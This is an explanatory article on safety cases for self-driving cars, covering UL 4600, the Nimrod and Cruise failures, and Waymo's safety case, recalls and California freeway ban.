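The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked Uber to complete its safety management system. According to Aurora, the NTSB closed that recommendation by June 2021, but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the date as April 2024. The NTSB also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review test applications. It closed that recommendation in December 2020.

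In two recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to submit a testing application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. When the NTSB reported, any other developer could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The Board's list gives no closing date for either recommendation.

The remaining two recommendations were that NHTSA make safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by then, while 62 held California test permits. NHTSA (2020) put off both recommendations the following March. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the self-assessments as voluntary and unevaluated, and says there are no federal requirements for managing risk when companies test automated cars on public roads.

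## UL 4600: what a safety case must contain

Critics of Uber's 2019 framework complained that it listed goals without stating how safe the vehicles had to be or what evidence would prove it. In April 2020 Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit that issues safety standards, published UL 4600, a standard for judging safety cases. It is 281 pages long, covers cars and other machines that operate without human supervision, and contains no driving test. Philip Koopman, its main author, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardises the safety case rather than the product.

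### What the standard leaves open

UL 4600 lets a company build its car with or without laser sensors, and develop it with or without the V model. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard has no pass or fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. The standard itself, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log listing the hazards the company has found, but any reasonable way of finding them can be acceptable. The company has less freedom over the form of the argument, which must lead from a top-level claim down to evidence.

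Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, as defined by the safety case itself. Whoever writes the case therefore decides what "safe" means, so a company could set itself an easy target. It would have to write that target down, which Uber had not done, but the standard gives an assessor no number to compare it with.

The argument also has to cover more than the car. UL (2023) uses "item" to mean the vehicle and the infrastructure, services and support processes its safety depends on. If a robotaxi's cameras need daily cleaning to work properly, the safety case has to include the cleaning.

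### The prompts

Most of the standard consists of lists. Chapters 5 to 17 set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses, and each clause lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. Koopman described them as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac.

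*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Developers have less freedom to leave aside a prompt with a higher grade. For example, the standard only highly recommends that companies measure their own safety culture and add up the risks of the whole item, so that many individually small risks do not go unnoticed. A pitfall is a warning about a known way of getting the argument wrong.

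Developers can skip prompts that are irrelevant to their vehicle, but they can't ignore a difficult condition just because they have excluded it from the operational design domain. UL gives the example of a car that is not meant to drive in snow. The safety case must still address unforecast snow that starts during a trip. The company might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates to make the occasional stop an acceptable risk.

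For machine learning, the developer has to consider whether the training and test data are wrong, incomplete or biased. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the voting draft and found that a claim about perception needed support from at least two measurements, the rate of missed objects and the rate of detected objects that weren't there. UL 4600 covers tools because a faulty simulator or data-processing program can produce false evidence. It covers maintenance because a car that was safe when new may not be safe with a badly aligned sensor. The safety case continues through repairs and software updates until the vehicle is retired. The prompts on non-drivers concern passengers, pedestrians, cargo handlers and mechanics, including people who deliberately interfere with the car.

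UL 4600 does not cover how well a safety driver supervises a test car, which is surprising because the project grew out of a talk at Underwriters Laboratories a month after the Tempe crash. A safety case that followed the standard could have exposed the flaws in Uber's tracking software, but not the risk of a driver watching television. Companies need a separate argument for road testing, such as the one Koopman and Osyk outlined in 2019.

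The second edition, published in March 2022, revised the requirements for sensors, object tracking, risk assessment and the assessment of the safety case itself, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) adds that occupants must be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition, published in March 2023, is 291 pages and introduced examples for trucks. The panel had been drafting a separate truck standard but decided that trucks were not different enough to need one.

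### A fragment about pedestrians at night

The robotaxi from the SOTIF example can illustrate a small part of such a case. Its developer has limited it to 50 km/h after dark and wants it to hit at most one person crossing in the dark per 50 million km of night driving. All the numbers are invented except the stopping distance, which is based on the earlier braking assumptions. This part of the case covers only pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing and are in view from at least 35 metres.

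| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At night, the car hits no more than one such person per 50 million km |
| Argument | The car needs 23 metres to stop, so it can stop for anyone it detects by 35 metres. It meets one such person per 1,000 km, detects at most 1 in 1,000 of them late, and hits at most 1 in 50 of those |
| Evidence from the road | With safety drivers aboard, the cars met 3,000 such people and detected all of them by 35 metres. The report also gives the rate of false detections |
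| Evidence from the track | The car stopped within 23 metres for a dummy in dark clothes, with and without a bicycle |
| Evidence from simulation | Engineers delayed the detection artificially, and the car hit the person in fewer than 1 in 50 runs |
| Safety performance indicator | Late detections among the latest 3,000 such people, with a threshold of three |

The 50 million km in the claim is 1,000 km multiplied by 1,000 and then by 50. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a night would encounter 3,000 such people in about 100 nights, while proving the 50 million km figure directly would take the same cars almost 14 years.

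Most of that saving depends on the simulator. If the car really hits 1 in 5 of the people it detects late, it will hit ten times as many people as the developer claims. UL 4600 expects the developer to consider how inaccurate its simulation might be, and a reviewer should spend more time on that step than on the track tests. Other claims would have to cover brake faults and people who step out from behind a van.

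### What happens when the indicator crosses its threshold

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false. The standard does not accept lagging indicators, such as collisions, without leading ones, such as late detections, which can give a warning before anybody is hurt.

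Suppose a software update raises the rate of late detections from almost zero to 1 in 100. The hundred cars meet about 30 of these people a night, so the fourth late detection, which crosses the threshold, would come after about two weeks. If the 1-in-50 figure is right, there is about an 8% chance that a car will have hit somebody by then. A company that counted only collisions would wait more than five months, on average, for the first one.

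Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen's software and automated driving companies, divide the response into changes to operations, to the system and to the safety case. The robotaxi company might lower the night speed limit to 40 km/h the same day, which would cut the stopping distance to about 16 metres. If the risk looked worse, it could stop driving at night or ground the fleet. Engineers would then look for the cause. If they found that all four late detections happened on streets where the city had installed dimmer lamps, they might keep the cars off those streets and retrain the network with recordings made there. Finally, the company would correct the argument in its safety case and check whether its indicators still suited the new software. Until then, it would have no valid argument for driving at 50 km/h at night.

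Like other monitoring after release, the indicator doesn't count people whom the car never detects. More generally, Ratiu and colleagues explain that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Reviewers could check a random sample of night recordings to find some of the people the car missed.

Ratiu and colleagues list eleven ways the scheme could fail, including a response that comes too late. They propose further monitors to catch such failures, such as one that raises an alarm if a crash happens even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. That check is sensible, but it works only after a crash, and they had not yet tried the monitors on a fleet.

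### How it fits with ISO 26262 and SOTIF

In his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman calls UL 4600 an umbrella for other standards. In the pedestrian example, work under ISO 26262 would support the claim that the brakes respond when the software commands them to. The SOTIF analysis would provide the acceptance criterion and show that the network has trouble with people pushing bicycles. Under UL 4600, the safety case must combine this evidence with the cleaning and maintenance into an argument that the robotaxi is safe.

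A company can use its compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence in its safety case, but UL 4600 does not require either standard. Mudunuri and colleagues see ISO/TS 5083 as complementing UL 4600 in a similar way, because it concentrates on how to design and test the automated driving system.

### Who wrote it

Koopman, who wrote the original proposal, was also a co-founder of Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services to developers of autonomous systems, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. The project began with a talk by Mike Wagner, the company's chief executive, and Underwriters Laboratories developed the standard in partnership with the company. Koopman later published a guidebook to the standard. A company that sells such tools and services benefits from a long standard that developers need help to follow.

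A panel of 31 experts, not Koopman, had the final say, and it approved the text after hundreds of outside comments. Its members came from developers such as Aurora, Argo AI and Uber, as well as from the Center for Auto Safety, an insurer, universities and the US Department of Transportation. Uber's Nat Beuse, who joined early, said the company had a lot to contribute because it had already been working on its own safety case. The developers on the panel had little reason to approve unnecessary work that would benefit Edge Case Research. They had more reason to welcome the standard's lack of a pass mark.

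### Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before.

The government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption discouraged them from looking for the hazard, and it is the same mistake as treating miles driven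 as proof of safety.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the manufacturer wrote the Nimrod's safety case without the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, and that very few of them knew it existed. The case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel could meet hot pipes. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session.

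Haddon-Cave concluded that such documents had become dangerous because they reassured people. But he did not want to abolish them, and still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who run the equipment help write them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) notes that Haddon-Cave thought a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence against careless safety cases, but weaker against safety cases in general.

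### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more fundamental criticism. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined whether regulators should rely on safety cases, and she summarised her argument in *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Reviewers have the same bias, so they may miss the same evidence. She also thought it impossible for regulators to have all the expertise needed to judge each new argument, and expected prescriptive rules based on past accidents to work better.

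The robotaxi's developer could easily make this mistake. After finding 3,000 people whom its cars detected in time, it might never ask how many of them were lying in the road or using a wheelchair. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research finding that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Critics disputed some of Leveson's claims. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, which *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called a "bold statement". The comparison is weak because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any kind of regulation. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew, and pointed out that companies presented the same arguments for the same equipment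 under safety-case rules and in civil aviation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) rejected the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but considered confirmation bias a credible risk.

Leveson's alternative, rules based on past accidents, was also hard to apply to driverless cars in 2020 because fully driverless cars had had hardly any accidents. After the Tempe crash, a regulator could have required cars to expect pedestrians away from crossings, but it would have had few other lessons to turn into rules.

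### How far UL 4600 answers the critics

The complaint UL 4600 answers best is that safety cases are ignored once they are written. The Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody. If the fleet had had a safety performance indicator for leaks, with a threshold, somebody would have had to explain why the aircraft was still safe when leaks crossed it. The explanation might have been bad, but the question would have come up while there was time to act.

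The prompts should also help companies miss fewer obvious hazards. They help counter confirmation bias by making authors consider problems they did not choose themselves. The indicators also help counter it, because they continue to provide evidence against the claims after release. But the company still chooses the claims, thresholds and tests.

Hawkins proposes a more direct remedy, which is for the people writing the argument to stop after each step and look for reasons it might fail. A challenge can contradict the claim, such as a recording of the robotaxi noticing someone only at 20 metres. It can also leave the claim open but weaken the support for it. For example, if nearly all of the 3,000 people were crossing under street lamps, there would be little evidence about unlit streets.

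Independent assessment is a weaker protection than it sounds. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and still missed the fatal risk. Under UL 4600, as Koopman described it in 2021, the independent assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while people within the development team do the detailed technical assessment. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases looked at process rather than substance. An assessor could confirm that the robotaxi's simulation report exists and supports the right claim without being the best person to judge whether the simulator is any good. The second edition revised the assessment requirements, but the assessor may still depend heavily on the company's own experts.

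The standard does little to address the length of safety cases or Leveson's worry about regulators' expertise. Koopman answers complaints about the standard's own size by saying that developers "only have to do the stuff that matters". But UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, expects a safety case for a fleet to address thousands of questions. Such a document is unlikely to be short, and a reader may struggle to find the few steps where most of the risk lies.

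### Who uses it, and who has checked

UL 4600 is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Gatik, which runs automated delivery trucks for companies such as Walmart, describes it as the foundation of its safety case framework. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* claims that vehicle makers and taxi companies have used it to create safety cases. The publisher is promoting its own standard, but the influence is real, and Aurora's framework also includes safety performance indicators. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) was more reserved, calling UL 4600 a "suggested standard".

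A company can use UL 4600 without conforming to it. Conformance requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor may be an employee of the company. Koopman encouraged developers to hire an outside firm. Underwriters Laboratories does not sell assessments, but a related for-profit company does and has a seat on the panel.

A company that passes gets no special certificate and need not publish anything. The assessor reports how far the company has met the standard's requirements, but the report does not include the safety case. Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room", so nobody can use public information to count the companies that conform. To judge a developer's claim that it uses UL 4600, a reader would need to know who assessed the safety case, whether that person worked for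 the developer, and which version of the software the assessment covered.

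## Cruise and Waymo: safety cases tested in service

Cruise and Waymo both said they used safety cases to decide when their cars could carry passengers without a safety driver. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street and the company failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. Waymo has a far better record and has published the method behind its safety case, but in November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

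### What Cruise had published

Cruise published a safety report in November 2022. *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) describes it as an account of the company's approaches, tenets and processes. When announcing the report, Cruise (2022) said its cars had driven 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". The company apparently never published its safety case, so outsiders could not see what Cruise claimed in it about, for example, how a car would behave after a crash.

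Cruise's main public argument was its crash record. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* reports that Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in their first million driverless miles, and that the company blamed other parties for all but two. Cruise concluded that its cars had far outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco. That may have been true of minor collisions, but a million miles was far too few to compare death rates. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, compared declaring victory so early to getting a medal after the first mile of a marathon. His slides are dated 24 October 2023, the day California suspended Cruise.

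### The crash on 2 October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes. At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

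| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. It has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, and later detects her only intermittently |
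| −0.78 | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead, and it does not brake |
| −0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time |

The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry term for a stable stop and nothing more. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when it detected that a wheel was slipping, and might have continued for up to 100 feet if it hadn't. The software never recognised that somebody was trapped, although one of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

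Quinn Emanuel stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman considers this true but incomplete. The Cruise car could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, and it had detected the developing danger well before that. It also more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its learned prediction software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

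The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was another hazard of the kind SOTIF covers. The bodywork partly blocked the laser sensors' view of the area where the car hit her, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

Pulling over was the worst decision. Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear the scene, but the car had already started to move. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote help after a collision and stay still until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

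Nobody outside Cruise knows for certain whether its safety case covered a person under the car. If it did, the evidence must have been weak. To support a claim that "after a collision, the car moves only if nobody is underneath", engineers would have needed a reliable way to detect someone there. A reviewer could have noticed that the car lacked one without imagining a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into its path, a scenario some Cruise staff later dismissed as an "insane hypothetical".

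### What Cruise told the authorities

The remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, knew almost at once that the car had hit someone, but Cruise first classified the crash as minor. Its crisis team established at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with her underneath. By the time Cruise briefed officials and journalists later that day, more than 100 people at the company knew, including the chief executive. What Cruise disclosed depended on the audience:

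- Journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.
- City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging.
- NHTSA did not hear about the dragging in its meeting, and Cruise left it out of written reports filed on 3 and 11 October.
- The DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging, and that it learned of it from another agency. Cruise says it tried to play the full video but had internet trouble.

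Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings on 3 October. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that it reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the DMV's staff.

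The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that the company paid the woman more than $8 million. The official penalties were much smaller. In 2024 California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

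Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because of its incomplete disclosure, and less because of the crash itself. That seems right, although the design failure would have been serious even if Cruise had reported it fully. A regulator who relies on a safety case also relies on the company to report when the case turns out to be wrong, and Cruise had shown that it might not do so.

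### How Waymo builds its safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains Waymo's method but does not report its results. The top-level claim, "absence of unreasonable risk", covers the whole driverless ride service, including remote and roadside assistance, because a car that drives well can still be part of an unsafe service.

Waymo divides hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where a sensor sits. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards arise elsewhere in the service, for example when an intruder gets into a car. Waymo needs acceptance criteria for each category, tied to measurements that can show whether the remaining risk is low enough.

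For driving behaviour, Favarò and colleagues use five dimensions to check whether the criteria leave anything out. The last column below applies them to a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Passing a school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | How much harm could follow | A child could die |
| Conflict role | Starting a conflict or responding to one | The car starts it |
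| Behavioural capability | Obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions | Obeying the law |
| Functionality status | Working normally or with reduced capability | Working normally |
| Level of aggregation | Judging individual events or only totals | Each illegal pass matters, even if nobody is hurt |

A crash-rate target alone would not cover this hazard until a car hit a child. The scheme makes such gaps easier to notice, but Waymo cannot use it to decide how often a car may pass a bus illegally or whether the evidence is good enough.

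Waymo therefore also assesses the credibility of the safety case. Reviewers work down from the top claim to check the argument and up from the test results to check the evidence. They also check whether teams followed the process. The assessment continues once the vehicles are in service, when experience should either increase confidence in the case or reveal a problem.

Favarò and colleagues, citing Leveson, hoped that publishing the method would reduce worries about confirmation bias. Publication probably helps a little, since a company can't quietly replace a public method after a bad result. But outsiders still can't see most of the thresholds, or how close the cars came to missing them.

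### What the auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They found that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases, as well as ISO 15026-2, a standard for such structured arguments. They also audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, with a site visit of several days.

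These audits are useful evidence that Waymo has a working process and doesn't just write a document for show. But Waymo describes the safety case audit as covering how the company manages its case, and doesn't mention any judgement that the cars were safe enough for a particular road. Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about audits after the Nimrod crash.

TÜV SÜD had tested the cars more directly in an earlier review. It took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). In November 2026 Waymo nevertheless recalled its fleet over how the cars respond to police directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car had followed an officer's directions,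 but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

The two findings are compatible, because recognising an officer's signal is easier than retaining it once a lorry hides the officer. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, and Cruise's software lost track of a woman just after a car hit her. The causes may differ, but a reviewer of any driving system should ask what it does when someone relevant to its driving is no longer visible.

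### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around one. The company's co-chief executive called this an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for a defect that could cause a car to slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. Waymo said it had finished updating the software of all 2,895 affected cars by 17 November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

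In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a car is cited only if somebody records and reports the violation.

Human error was also a problem. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's account, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 but continued after a remote agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If so, the agent gave the car a dangerous answer even though the remote assistance programme had recently passed an audit.

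Waymo's argument almost certainly covered this hazard, since stopping for school buses is an ordinary rule of the road and Waymo's method includes obeying the law. The evidence that the first fix worked was evidently too weak. Stopped buses are common enough that Waymo could have gathered better evidence. By the zero-failure formula, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped buses. If each of the 2,895 cars met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet would reach that number in about two weeks. Waymo could have begun with safety drivers aboard, or tested many variations on a track, before relying on the fix.

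### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the launch that collisions on freeways would be more severe and that construction and police activity could differ from those on city streets. Construction and police activity were both involved when California withdrew permission a year later.

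| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo then pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars |
| July | It resumes freeway rides after a software update |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
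| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from all California freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic |

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the June recall's explanation that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that in May his car sped up past construction signs and lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

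The DMV found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action Waymo took after May. The ban has no end date, and before it can be lifted Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

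Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, which California could not have required. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The lack of injuries is good news, but it does not address the DMV's finding, which was about the danger to workers in the construction zones.

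Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closures. It is unclear whether these were the three cars near Burlingame, an incident the DMV dates to 5 November.

HeadTopics reports at least 13 entries into construction zones over five weeks in the spring, or about 2.6 a week. There were 11 in the roughly six weeks before the ban, or about 1.8 a week. The fleet had grown, so the rate per mile may have fallen further, but the drop is disappointing for a fix meant to make freeway driving safe enough to resume.

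As with the school buses, Waymo knew about the hazard and had weak evidence that its fix had worked. In 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* had committed the company to entering new operating conditions only when its methods supported a finding that it was ready. If Waymo had a safety performance indicator for closed lanes, 11 entries into them should have crossed any sensible threshold, and the company should have stopped freeway rides before the state ordered it to. Unlike Cruise, Waymo shows no sign of having concealed its incidents. It reported those of 9 November to NHTSA and filed the recalls itself.

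By 30 November Waymo had completed the update for police directing traffic but had not announced a finished remedy for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. The cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with safety drivers.

### Why Waymo's crash record can still be good

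Waymo's injury crash rate is far below its human benchmark, and none of these incidents contradicts that figure. But the published comparison covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence of whether the cars can handle a closed freeway lane at 65 mph. The crash count also excludes incidents in which a car passes a school bus or drives between cones without hitting anyone.

Even fatal mistakes could have little effect on the average. If cars kept entering closed lanes at the autumn rate of about 95 times a year, and one entry in 100 (an invented figure) killed or seriously injured a worker, that would add about one such crash a year. Over the roughly 200 million miles the fleet drives annually, this would reduce Waymo's advantage over human drivers in serious-injury crashes from 95% to about 93%. The fleet would still be much safer than human drivers overall, but a regulator would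 have good reason to keep it away from road crews.

Fleet growth can also increase total crashes, which residents notice, even while the crash rate the company usually quotes is falling. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year, while its analysis of federal data shows the company's crash rate per mile falling. If a fleet drives four times as far with a crash rate 25% lower, it has three times as many crashes.

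The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had argued to NHTSA that reducing crashes was not enough, because driverless cars also created new hazards that no state or federal agency was counting. Some of these hazards affect many cars at once, as Koopman and Widen had warned. In December 2025 a blackout in San Francisco left Waymos stalled at dark junctions. HeadTopics reports that at least 63 had to be retrieved manually and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. California now collects reports of immobilised cars. But a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane might not appear in any of the new routine reports, because it neither gets stuck nor brakes hard.

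Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and enter closed lanes, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often. Waymo could help by publishing how many stopped buses and lane closures its cars encounter and how many they handle correctly. The closure figures would be more useful for the DMV's decision about freeways than another year of good crash statistics from city streets.

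## What drove the turn: crashes, regulators, insurers or standards

California adopted its requirement for a safety case in April 2026, about seven months before it barred driverless Waymos from freeways. By that April, engineers had been arguing for a decade that miles driven could not prove a car safe, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg, a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a woman along a street, and the reinsurer Swiss Re had studied Waymo's insurance claims. Each is a plausible reason for the change, but the dates fit some better than others.

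| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | ISO begins work on SOTIF |
| March 2018 | Uber's car kills Herzberg in Tempe |
| July 2019 | Uber publishes its safety case framework |
| April 2020 | Underwriters Laboratories publishes UL 4600 |
| August 2022 | The European Union adopts rules for fully automated vehicles |
| October 2023 | Cruise's car drags a pedestrian |
| May 2024 | Britain passes the Automated Vehicles Act |
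| December 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo publish their largest claims study |
| April 2026 | California adopts its new rules |
| June 2026 | The United Nations vehicle forum adopts two sets of rules |

The order of events rules out a few simple explanations for the turn, but it isn't enough to establish what caused it. The reasons regulators gave and the terms they borrowed are also evidence.

### Standards before the first death

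ISO began work on SOTIF while it was revising ISO 26262, about two years before the Tempe crash, so the crash cannot have prompted it. Koopman and Wagner published their objections to the V model in the year that work began. ISO 26262 already called for a safety case.

The United Nations also started early. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, dates the UN's automated driving programme to 2015. Canada's delegate recalled in January 2026 that the work had begun a decade earlier, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. But starting a programme is different from deciding to rely on safety cases. The UN forum's framework document, which set up separate work on requirements and on validation, dates from 2019, so the Tempe crash could have influenced it.

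The crash's influence on UL 4600 is harder to judge, because the project grew out of a talk given a month after Herzberg's death. The crash may well have made the audience more receptive, but the main technical objections predated it.

The law's vocabulary is the best evidence that standards shaped it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "functional safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. This is almost exactly ISO's division between ISO 26262 and SOTIF. The European Commission explains that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement performance tests because the systems are so complex. It mentions no crash, but the preamble to a technical regulation rarely would.

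### What each crash changed

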